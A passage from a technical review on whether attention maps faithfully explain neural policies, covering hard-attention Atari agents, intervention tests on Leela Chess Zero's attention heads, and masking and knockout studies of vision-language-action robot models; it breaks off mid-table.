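Hard selection discards far more information than the DeepMind agent's attention does. The DeepMind agent's heads pass on both what is on the screen and where it is, while this agent's controller gets only positions. Tang and colleagues think positions alone may not be enough for more complicated tasks.

The loss may not show up in ordinary scores. In Riverraid, a game about flying a plane along a river, Blüml and colleagues' masks removed the river from the image. Agents with these masks averaged 7,939, about the same as agents that saw everything, which averaged 7,849. When the researchers changed the river's layout, the masked agents' average fell to 2,904, while the others' fell only to 6,689. The masked agents had apparently memorised the river's usual course during training, so their behaviour depended on knowledge that no map of their inputs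 could have shown.

Training is also harder. CMA-ES tracks how every pair of parameters varies together, which takes a table of about 13 million entries for this agent and would take about 200 billion for the PPO agent. Pinto and Tavares found that evolution tends to get stuck because the controller adapts to whatever the attention module currently selects, so any large change in the selection makes the agent worse. Gradient methods can handle hard selection by sampling different selections, but *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* warns that the resulting gradient estimates can be very noisy.

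The tasks have also been simpler. Tang and colleagues used only two games with three actions each, compared with 57 games for the DeepMind agent. In *Towards Self-Attention Based Visual Navigation in the Real World* (2022), Ruiz-Serra, White and colleagues applied the same design to 3D mazes, where the agent learned to navigate with fewer than 4,000 parameters. Keeping fewer patches raised the score but made the agent worse in unfamiliar mazes. Giving the agent depth information made it less likely to select wall patterns and the score panel. The researchers also ran the attention module on photographs of real places, but judged the selected patches only by eye.

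### Hard selection in 2025 and 2026

Some newer designs select patches but no longer guarantee that only those patches directly affect the action. The robot policy in *Think Proprioceptively* (2026) removes unselected patches before the main model processes the image, but adds a summary computed from all the patches, so an unselected patch can still affect the movement directly. *Attention from Action, for Action* (2026) describes a robot policy that can crop the image to a box around the selected patches. The box also includes any unselected patches between them, so selecting two patches in opposite corners would keep the whole image.

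Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents can learn from a small selection of visual features. Using recordings of people playing six Atari games, they trained a network to produce a mask marking the features that predicted the players' actions. They then trained new agents on only those features, with an average mask value of 16%. These agents scored 1.10 times as much as agents with the full view, but the difference was not significant. They scored significantly more than agents trained with the inverted mask, although in Freeway the inverted mask worked about as well as the full view.

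The selected features were therefore sufficient, but the masks came from human play and can't show what an agent with the full view relies on. Krauss and Yairi also point out that the masking network reads the whole frame, so locations it blacks out can still influence what it keeps.

*CausalWAM* (2026) comes closer to testing faithfulness because it restricts the input of an already trained robot policy. On four simulated tasks, the part of the policy that chooses movements received only the image tokens the policy had selected, or an equal number of random ones. The robot kept most of its normal success rate with the selected tokens and lost substantially more of it with random tokens on every task.

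The random control rules out the possibility that any selection of that size would be enough. But these were the four tasks at which the policy was already best, and in normal operation it can also use the full image to choose actions. The selected tokens could be nearly sufficient even if the robot was relying on others. Checking this would require removing the selected tokens, keeping the rest and seeing whether the robot failed.

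## A chess network whose attention heads were tested by intervention

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built around a transformer with 360 attention heads. The transformer has no selection step like the one in Tang and colleagues' driving agent, so its design doesn't guarantee that its attention maps are faithful. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) intervened on particular heads to test whether the network looks ahead, meaning that its choice of move depends on information about moves it would make later.

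### Chess squares as tokens

Leela's transformer treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens, much as a language model treats the words of a text. Each square has a vector of 768 numbers, which at first describes little more than what stands on the square. In each of the 15 layers, 24 heads pass information between squares. The weight $A_{ij}$ that square $i$ gives to square $j$ comes from a query and a key, as in standard attention, but the network also adds a score computed from the whole board before applying softmax. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. The row for g6, drawn over the board, shows which squares supply information to g6 through that head.

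*Chessformer* (2026), which describes a related design, points out that a token for each square can specialise in that square instead of representing the entire board. This makes the attention maps easier to interpret. The last part of Leela's network also scores a move from just two vectors, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about later moves might also be stored at the squares of those moves.

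Leela learns from games it plays against itself, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. Before each move, a search guided by the network's policy and value estimate explores many possible continuations, visiting promising moves more often. The policy learns to predict each move's share of the visits, and the value estimate learns to predict the result of the game. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from the search records of an earlier Leela network.

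The researchers switched the search off, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single pass through the network. A slightly smaller Leela network playing without search has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above that of most amateurs.

### One puzzle through three tests

In one of the test puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, even though the rook is still on d4.

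The main test is activation patching. The researchers run the network on the original position and on a slightly altered one that makes the knight move much less attractive. Here the change is on h6, on the same file as h4. They then run the original position again, but replace the vector for one square in one layer with the one from the altered run. If the probability of the knight move falls, the original vector contained information the network needed to choose that move.

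A program picked changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a much weaker network, so that the test would target something subtler than simple rules of thumb.

In an early layer, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In a middle layer, patching h4 had the largest effect, and in a late layer it was g6, where the knight lands. The pattern held on average over about 22,500 puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. Patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

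The information must somehow get from h4 to g6, so the researchers patched each head's output in turn to find out how. One head in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. They interpreted its attention map only after this test. The weight from the first move's target square to the third move's target square was often large, and in 29.8% of puzzles it was the largest of the map's 4,096 weights.

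In the knight puzzle, this is the weight that g6 gives to h4. Setting it to zero removes the term $A_{g6,h4}\,v_{h4}$ from what g6 receives and leaves the head's other weights unchanged. Across the puzzles, zeroing the corresponding weight lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of them, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

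Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that tries to extract a particular fact from a network's vectors. Given the first move's target square $t_1$, it predicts the third move's target square $t_3$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the vector at square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The probe copies the way L12H12 compares queries with keys. For the knight puzzle, it would compare the vector at g6 with the vectors at all 64 squares and should choose h4. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. This shows that the network contains the information, and the patching shows that information on that square affects the move.

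### From an attention map to a tested explanation

Mott and colleagues used attention maps alone to infer that their Ms. Pac-Man agent scanned future paths. Jenner and colleagues treated the map of L12H12 as a hypothesis and tested two predictions that could have failed. If the head carries information from h4 to g6, removing the weight between those squares should make the knight move less likely, and removing the others should matter less. The comparison with the other 4,095 weights also makes it unlikely that just any disturbance to the head would have had the same effect.

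The map alone would have been a poor guide. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, and it took patching to single out L12H12. Even within that head, the largest weight was a different one in about 70% of the puzzles. The map also doesn't show what information passes from h4 to g6. By layer 12, that information could come from anywhere on the board.

Jenner and colleagues used the same approach on a larger group of heads. In attention maps, they found 22 heads whose weights resembled a knight's moves, 27 a bishop's and 29 a rook's. They suspected that these heads help work out the consequences of later moves. If the third move is a rook move, for example, the rook heads might compute what the rook will attack from its new square.

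To test this, the researchers took puzzles that continued beyond the third move. In the heads for the piece making that move, they zeroed the weights that carried information out of the move's target square, except to the square the piece came from. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or for a random square, had little effect. This is strong evidence that the heads do more than their maps show. Someone who saw only a map shaped like a rook's moves could reasonably have assumed the head dealt with rooks already in place.

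Interventions can also show whether a head affects the policy or the value estimate. L12H12 affected both. L14H3 was very important to the estimated probability of winning but did not stand out for the choice of move, so its attention map would be a doubtful explanation of why Leela played a particular move.

### Selected puzzles and unexplained heads

The researchers kept about 2.5% of 900,000 puzzles. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. This is a sensible way to find positions that need look-ahead, but it can't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. It also makes the third move much easier for the probe to predict, because the replies are forced and Leela plays the line correctly.

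The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6. When Jenner and colleagues analysed the other 17% separately, most results were similar but weaker. The result for L12H12 reversed, with zeroing the other 4,095 weights having more effect than zeroing the weight between the two target squares. They suggest that the head may have a different function in these positions, so its attention map can't have one fixed interpretation.

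Apart from the 78 piece-movement heads and L12H12, 281 heads remain unexplained. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't described the algorithm, and they don't know why the squares of the opponent's moves seem to matter so little.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network and sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's target square and the third move went elsewhere, especially if checkmate followed. Another head, L12H17, was more active in longer puzzles without checkmate. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. An investigator who tested heads one at a time might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't look ahead in those puzzles.

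Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh. In 609 puzzles, Leela divided its probability about equally between two good first moves. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as expected if the network compares the two lines. But Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. The difference would matter most in unfamiliar positions, where learned patterns may no longer apply.

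Which heads matter can also change without any retraining. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that learned to imitate human players and takes a skill rating as one of its inputs. Litman disabled each of its 128 heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured the change $m_\ell$ in a move's score from the heads of each layer $\ell$. The average depth of the heads' influence is then

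$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

This depth increased by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest rating for moves in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for the same kind of attack by a pawn, bishop or rook. These shifts are modest in a network of eight layers, but they came from changing one input while every learned parameter stayed the same. A ranking of important heads at one rating may therefore not hold at another.

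### Puzzles solved in the middle layers but not in the output

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved. Sandmann and colleagues also examined some that it failed, applying the network's final policy computation to the vectors after each layer to see which move it would choose if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the output. Using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

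Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square still had an unusually large effect, and probes could predict that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. They also repeated the test of L12H12 with a better control. The table covers 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown signs of look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Its percentages refer to that point.

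| Weights set to zero | Correct move no longer on top | Log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Third to first target square, L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 others in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Largest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Third to first target square, L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Largest other weight in each of these two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

The control with the largest other weight is particularly useful for judging attention maps because removing a large weight usually had little effect unless it was the one specified in the look-ahead explanation. The results for L13H3 also show that one head can partly substitute for another, so testing L12H12 alone underestimates how much the network depends on this route.

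Yet the network chose the wrong move in all these puzzles. Of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, 87.3% required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. To test whether this preference caused the errors, they altered the vectors at layer 13 so that the network put less emphasis on reducing threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change corrected 519 answers and spoiled 129, and random changes helped far less.

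This is good evidence that a preference for safe play causes many of the failures, though Sandmann and colleagues don't explain how the network implements it. The preference also limits what anyone can predict from L12H12, because a person could correctly establish that the head was carrying information about a winning sacrifice and still wrongly expect the network to play it.

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention layer, and only the MLP block that follows displaced it. That block has no attention weights, so no attention map would reveal the cause in these cases.

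Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, therefore include the MLP blocks in their analysis of a newer Leela network. They approximate each layer with many simple components, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. In an attention feature, each square supplies a single number, so the contribution of square $j$ to square $i$ is

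$$z_{ij} = A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Unlike an ordinary attention map, a map of these contributions includes the value and its sign.

Lin and colleagues used the method on a position in which White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. By removing features and measuring how the probabilities changed, they traced the checkmate's low probability to features related to the pawn on g2 that overestimated the need to defend. This explains a single position, and they describe it only as a possible source of the network's blind spots.

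## Attention maps against masking tests in robot arms

A robot arm's cameras mostly show table, wall and shadow, whereas a chess network receives an exact description of the board. A robot policy can easily come to depend on something accidental, such as a reflection that was always in the same place in the human demonstrations. A faithful attention map would make such mistakes easy to spot. To check whether the maps are faithful, researchers have compared them with masking tests, a kind of erasure test in which they hide parts of the camera image and measure how much the robot's action changes.

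### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a vision-language model, so it starts with general knowledge of images and text. It takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a common example, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, on a simulated arm with three cameras.

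A vision encoder divides each image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and turns each patch into a vector. A language model with about 2 billion parameters then combines these vectors with the instruction, such as "close the jar". The action expert, a network with about 300 million parameters, uses attention to take information from the language model's output and produces the movements.

The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps, a method called flow matching. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it learns. Training mixes a demonstrated movement $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

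$$a_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau\, a$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). Given $a_\tau$, $\tau$, the images and the instruction, the network learns to predict $a - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the movement. If the noise is −0.2 and the demonstrated joint angle is 0.6, the correct prediction is 0.8. In use, a robot that starts from −0.2 and takes three steps of a third of 0.8 each arrives at 0.6.

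Each run of π0.5 produces 16 commands of eight numbers each, seven for the joint angles and one for the gripper. The arm carries out the first eight commands in 0.4 seconds, and then the model runs again on new images.

An attention map of such a model could come from several places. The vision encoder's attention connects image patches with one another before the instruction enters the computation, while the action expert's attention connects the movements with the images and the instruction. The choice of layer also matters. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 real-world trials when its action expert could use the images and instruction only in layers 14–16, and in 64 when it could use them in every layer. A map from any other layer may therefore show weights the robot doesn't need.

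### Imitation and reinforcement learning

According to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), most vision-language-action models learn mainly from recorded demonstrations, by predicting the movement a person made in each situation. Developers sometimes add reinforcement learning afterwards. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes one such model, π*0.6, a successor to π0.5.

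Attention is computed the same way however a network was trained, so an attention map leaves out the value vectors in a robot arm just as it does in an Atari agent. But how often the map is misleading may differ. A policy trained by imitation learns whatever helps it predict the next movement in recorded scenes, including cues that merely accompanied the right movement. A reinforcement learning agent chooses its own actions during training and loses reward when relying on a cue leads to a bad one. It can still learn to rely on the wrong cue if that cue never fails in training, as happened with the agents that followed the opponent's paddle in Pong. Robot studies can therefore show that a kind of mismatch is possible in reinforcement learning agents, but the percentages they report don't apply to those agents.

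Oh and colleagues investigated what reinforcement learning changes in π0.5, concentrating on its timestep modules, which give the action expert the current stage of refinement from noise. These modules scale and shift the expert's internal vectors, and they receive neither the images nor the instruction. In policies tuned by reinforcement learning in simulation, the researchers restored some parameters to their earlier values. The table gives success rates on four sets of simulated tasks.

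| Parameters kept from reinforcement learning | LIBERO | ManiSkill | MetaWorld | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 42.2% | 42.8% | 61.8% |
| All | 96.5% | 89.1% | 69.2% | 87.7% |
| Timestep modules only | 95.1% | 87.5% | 69.6% | 87.0% |
| Attention and feed-forward layers only | 90.5% | 49.4% | 54.6% | 62.7% |

When only the timestep modules keep their changes from reinforcement learning, the vision encoder is the same as before, so it produces an identical attention map for any given image. Success on ManiSkill still more than doubled, a change that the encoder's attention maps could not have revealed. The action expert's attention could still differ, because the timestep modules alter the vectors it uses to compute its queries. In another model, GR00T N1.5, the timestep modules alone recovered only a fifth of the improvement.

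Tests of attention in robots tuned by reinforcement learning are rare. *Goal-Guided Transformer-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Autonomous Navigation* (2023) describes one on a wheeled robot, whose attention network learned from 200 human demonstrations before reinforcement learning trained the policy. In simulation, the researchers cut the strongest attention weights to a tenth of their value. The success rate fell sharply, though the reported figure of 62.5% could be either the new rate or the size of the drop. The robot clearly needed those weights in some way, but the researchers didn't weaken an equal amount of attention elsewhere for comparison, so the result doesn't show that the areas with the strongest attention mattered more than others.

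In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model in four simulated environments, including a grid of ice with holes to avoid. The model's average attention to an image token rose slightly, from 0.340 to 0.358 of the average for all tokens. To see whether such a shift could matter, they took the model from before this training and added a constant to the attention scores of all image tokens in the later layers. Its accuracy at counting the holes rose from 28.9% to 33.9%, while favouring text tokens instead lowered it to 23.3%. This is evidence that the total attention on the image affects the model's answers, but they didn't test its actions or whether an attention map correctly shows which part of the image mattered.

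No study seems to have tested whether attention maps are faithful in a robot arm tuned by reinforcement learning. The evidence below comes from policies that learned by imitation.

### Masking what a driving controller attended to

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, were early to treat the regions highlighted by an attention map as possible influences on a network's output that still needed testing. They trained a network on recordings of human driving to predict how sharply a car should turn. The network used softmax attention over 200 locations in the camera image.

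To test a map, they scattered 500 random points over the image, placing more where the attention was higher, and used a clustering algorithm to group the points into blobs. They then blacked out one blob at a time and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. If it didn't, they removed the blob from the map.

Kim and Canny discarded 62% of the blobs on a dataset of highway and city driving and 58% on one of highway driving. Their explanation is that attention has to pass on everything that might matter, and the later layers select what does. For example, the network attended to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand.

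The network's design makes this plausible. Kim and Canny found that it predicted better when it kept the 200 weighted vectors separate instead of adding them up. As in Mask-Attention A3C, the later layers can then treat each location differently and ignore one that is bright on the attention map.

The percentages depend on how large an effect had to be to count, which Kim and Canny don't specify. Masking one blob at a time may also discard blobs that matter, because blacking out the left lane marking may change nothing while the right one is still visible. The test masks only regions that the attention map highlighted, so it can't find influences outside them.

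### A masking score for π0.5

In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues hide many parts of the image at once, which deals better with such redundancy. They divide each camera image into a 7 by 7 grid and randomly choose which cells stay sharp, replacing the rest with a blurred copy of the image. They run π0.5 on the altered images, measure how far its action moves from the original action, and repeat this with 100 random masks. The score of location $i$ is

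$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1 - m_{k,i})\, \lVert \hat a_k - a^* \rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of masks, $a^*$ is the original action and $\hat a_k$ is the action under mask $k$. The number $m_{k,i}$ is 1 if mask $k$ leaves location $i$ sharp and 0 if it blurs it, and $p$ is the probability that a location stays sharp, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.3. The score is roughly the average change in action when location $i$ is blurred.

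Suppose an image contains only a jar and a wall, each with a 0.5 probability of staying sharp, and the action depends only on the jar.

| Blurred | Change in action |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Wall | 0 |
| Jar | 4 |
| Jar and wall | 4 |

The jar's score is (4 + 4) / 2 = 4, and the wall's is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. The wall gets half the jar's score because one of the masks blurs both, even though blurring the wall has no effect on the action. The ranking is still correct, and Zhang and colleagues point out that subtracting the average change, which is 2 here, would not alter the ranking. But someone looking at a heat map of the raw scores could easily think the wall mattered.

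### Reliance on the background and task success

Zhang and colleagues then calculate how much of the apparently important area is irrelevant background. The simulator labels every pixel as part of the robot, part of an object or surface the task needs, or background. They take the highest-scoring 10% of locations, $H$, and find the share that lies in the background, $B$:

$$\text{nuisance ratio} = \frac{|H \cap B|}{|H|}$$

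If 20 of the top 50 locations are background, the ratio is 0.4.

After training on demonstrations of 18 simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 59% of trials on those tasks and 24% on 23 new ones. Across all 41 tasks, each repeated with five random seeds, the correlation between the nuisance ratio and the success rate was −0.77. The robot did worse on tasks where its actions seemed to depend more on the background.

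The correlation is strong, accounting for about 59% of the variation in success, but it is probably somewhat overstated. Zhang and colleagues tried five cutoffs for the highest-scoring locations, from 1% to 20%, and −0.77 is the strongest of the five correlations. The 205 data points also come from only 41 tasks, many of which had almost the same success rate with every seed.

The correlation doesn't establish that relying on the background caused the failures. New tasks are harder for many reasons, and a policy that doesn't recognise the relevant object may respond more to everything else. A better test would change the wall or lighting in the simulator, as Atrey and colleagues changed the state of a game, and see whether success falls most on the tasks with the highest ratios. Zhang and colleagues also don't report the same correlation for attention maps, so −0.77 isn't evidence that masking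 predicts success better than attention does.

The ratio has two other weaknesses. First, it shows where the highest scores are but not how high they are. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that some vision-language-action models keep making similar movements even when their camera images are completely masked. In such a model, even the top 10% of locations might have almost no effect on the action, and the ratio would not reveal this. Second, the ratio depends on what people label as irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues count shadows as distractions, but a gripper's shadow could help a robot judge its height above the table.

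### Comparing the masking score with attention

To compare the maps directly, Zhang and colleagues altered only the background in 1,000 episodes by adding texture, warping the shapes, or blurring random patches. Each time, they measured how much the robot's action and each type of map changed. They assumed that a faithful map should change more when the action changes more.

Changes in the masking map correlated with how much the action changed at 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for the three kinds of alteration. The correlations were 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40 for a third type of map, based on the length of each patch's vector. On average, changes in the masking map accounted for about half of the variation in how much the action changed, compared with about a third for attention.

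The criterion favours the masking score because Zhang and colleagues compute that score from changes in the policy's action. If an altered background changes the action, it also changes the 100 masked actions that make up the map. An attention map has no built-in connection to the action. The blurred patches favour the masking score further, because the researchers made them the same way as the score's own masks.

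A faithful attention map can also stay the same when the action changes, as with the displayed score in Amidar. If a robot relies on a reflection, a correct map will highlight the reflection both before and after someone distorts it, even though the distortion changes how the arm moves.

The attention in this comparison is also an odd choice for explaining an action, because the instruction doesn't affect it. Zhang and colleagues took it from the last layer of the vision encoder, averaged it over the heads and added up what each patch received from all the others, much as Tang and colleagues' driving agent does. The same camera image would therefore give the same map whether the robot was about to close the jar or push it aside. Given this limitation, correlations of 0.49 to 0.64 are fairly high. Attention carried information about when the action would change, though the comparison doesn't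 show whether the action expert's attention would have done better.

Zhang and colleagues also added noise to the background in 200 episodes where noise affected the action least, and checked that the maps stayed the same. The average similarity was 0.995 for masking, 0.959 for attention and 0.999 for vector length, where 1 means identical. Vector length scored highest, although it was the least faithful method by the previous test. This test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map that never changed would score 1.

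A fairer comparison would judge each map by a result that wasn't used to make either one. Researchers could remove the regions ranked highest in each map, with a method other than the blurring that produced the score, and count how often the robot still completes the task. They would also need to remove random regions of the same size as a control.

### The action expert's attention

*ActGaze* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the attention that π0.5 uses when it produces movements. The researchers trained π0.5 on four high-precision tasks, such as inserting a straw and plugging in a connector, and people drew boxes around the relevant regions in 200 frames from each camera. The attention's average alignment with these boxes was only 16.3%.

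The robot might have depended on the background, so this alone doesn't show that the attention map was unfaithful. But Zhu and colleagues also ran masking tests on the same policy, blurring small regions of the images and recording how much worse the policy became at predicting the demonstrated movement. They then trained a separate network, which they call a gaze head, to predict these results from the unaltered images. The gaze head's alignment with the boxes was 40.3%, so the robot seems to have relied on the relevant objects more than its attention map suggested.

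The two measures aren't quite equivalent, because the masking test here records only losses of accuracy. If masking a background region changed the movement without making it less accurate, the test would not count that change, which may have pushed the gaze head towards the boxes.

Zhu and colleagues then continued training the robot with a penalty for attention that differed from the gaze head's predictions. Attention alignment rose to 35.7%, and average success on the real robot rose from 77.0% to 91.5%. *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) similarly reports that retraining a different type of robot model concentrated both its attention and the measured influence on the area where the hand touches the object. Developers can apparently train a robot's attention to agree better with masking tests, but anyone relying on the resulting map would still have to check the agreement in new scenes.

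### The cost of masking

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one run of π0.5 takes about 0.08 seconds and also produces the attention weights. A masking analysis with 100 masks takes about 5.2 seconds, 66 times as long. By then the arm has made about 13 more decisions, so a warning that it had relied on a reflection could easily arrive after it had dropped the jar.

Even with 50 masks, the analysis takes 2.6 seconds, too long for a robot that makes a decision every 0.4 seconds. At about 0.05 seconds per mask, only about eight masks would fit into that interval, far too few to distinguish 49 grid cells reliably. The masks don't depend on one another, so an operator could spread them over a dozen or more processors, but the extra hardware would add to the cost. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for safety checks before deployment and for investigating failures afterwards. On real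 robots, computing the nuisance ratio would also require another model to separate objects from background, and that model's errors would affect the ratio.

Even a masking test measures only the immediate change in action, and a large change may be harmless if the robot can soon correct it. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, therefore rerun the whole task. They replace an input, such as the wrist camera's image, with an average image during one phase, let the robot continue, and record whether it succeeds. In 30 simulated tasks, this method was more faithful than measuring the immediate change at identifying the information that success depended on. In 25 of those tasks, the most important input changed between phases.

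These reruns take far more computation. Kim and Park add the inputs back in 128 random orders, so a task with three phases and four inputs takes more than 1,500 runs. They also treat a whole camera image as one input, so their results don't show which part of the image mattered.

Zhu and colleagues' gaze head is a possible compromise for live monitoring. The masking happens during training, and afterwards a small network predicts the masking results directly from the camera images. However, the gaze head learned from scenes like those in the demonstrations, so its prediction could be wrong in an unfamiliar scene, where a person most needs to know what the robot is relying on. Only a new masking test would reveal the error.

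## Robots that attend to the right object and ignore the instruction

When a robot arm reaches for a mug, an attention map that is bright on the mug doesn't show whether the robot would have reached for a plate if asked to. Even so, an operator who sees the map will probably conclude that the robot understood the request. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured where two vision-language-action models attended, then blocked the models' access to images or text and edited their instructions.

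The two models were π0.5 and OpenVLA. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and outputs each movement as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model outputs words. Its input is the image patches, followed by a fixed question with the instruction inserted. The researchers tested both models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in four suites of ten. The Object suite varies the objects, Spatial varies their arrangement and Goal varies what the robot has to do. LIBERO-10 has longer tasks, often with two steps, such as turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it.

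### Where π0.5 and OpenVLA attend

Shi and colleagues averaged the attention that the action tokens gave to each image patch, and compared the resulting map with the simulator's record of where everything was. Let $A_j$ be the attention on patch $j$, $R$ the patches that show a given region, and $H$ the tenth of all patches with the most attention. Two of their measures are

$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{j \in R} A_j}{\sum_j A_j} \qquad\qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|H \cup R|}$$

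Mass is the share of image attention that falls on the region. IoU, or intersection over union, is 1 if the patches with the most attention coincide with the region and 0 if they don't overlap it. The hit rate is how often the single patch with the most attention lies in the region.

| Measure on LIBERO-10 | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, robot and task objects | 63.3% | 58.8% |
| IoU, robot and task objects | 0.223 | 0.197 |
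| IoU, task objects only | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| Hit rate, robot and task objects | 63.5% | 96.0% |
| Hit rate, task objects only | 42.1% | 36.0% |

The IoU figures look low partly because $H$ always contains a tenth of the patches. In an image of 256 patches, $H$ has 26, so an object that covers eight patches can't have an IoU above 8/26, or 0.31. Mass also depends on the size of the region, since even attention would put 30% of its weight on a region that fills 30% of the image. OpenVLA's 96% hit rate is also less impressive than it seems, because the brightest patch was often on the robot itself.

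Still, the maps were sensible. In the stove task, π0.5's attention moved from the stove to the moka pot as the task progressed. The maps also agreed fairly well with a masking test, in which Shi and colleagues painted over parts of the camera image with the background colour. In π0.5, the brightest patch was on the task object 42% of the time, on the gripper 17% and on the rest of the arm 5%. Hiding the object cut success on LIBERO-10 from 75% to 0%, hiding the gripper cut it to 8.4%, and hiding the rest of the arm cut it to 52.6%, so the more often a region had held the brightest patch, the more hiding it reduced success. OpenVLA's map was less informative. Its brightest patch was most often on the gripper, but hiding any of the three regions lowered success by about the same amount, from 54% to between 5% and 11%.

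### Blocking images or text

An attention knockout stops one group of tokens from attending to another while the model runs. Shi and colleagues did this by setting the blocked attention scores to $-\infty$ before softmax. This has the same effect as setting those weights to zero and rescaling the rest.

Both models first combine the images with the text and then generate the action, so the researchers could block attention at either stage. The table gives success rates over 200 trials per suite, with each knockout applied in every layer.

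| Model and what was blocked | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, nothing | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5, images during action generation | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5, all text during action generation | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π0.5, only the instruction during action generation | 86.0% | 97.0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| π0.5, exchange between images and instruction beforehand | 0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
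| π0.5, that exchange and all text during action generation | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenVLA, nothing | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA, images during action generation | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
| OpenVLA, all text during action generation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

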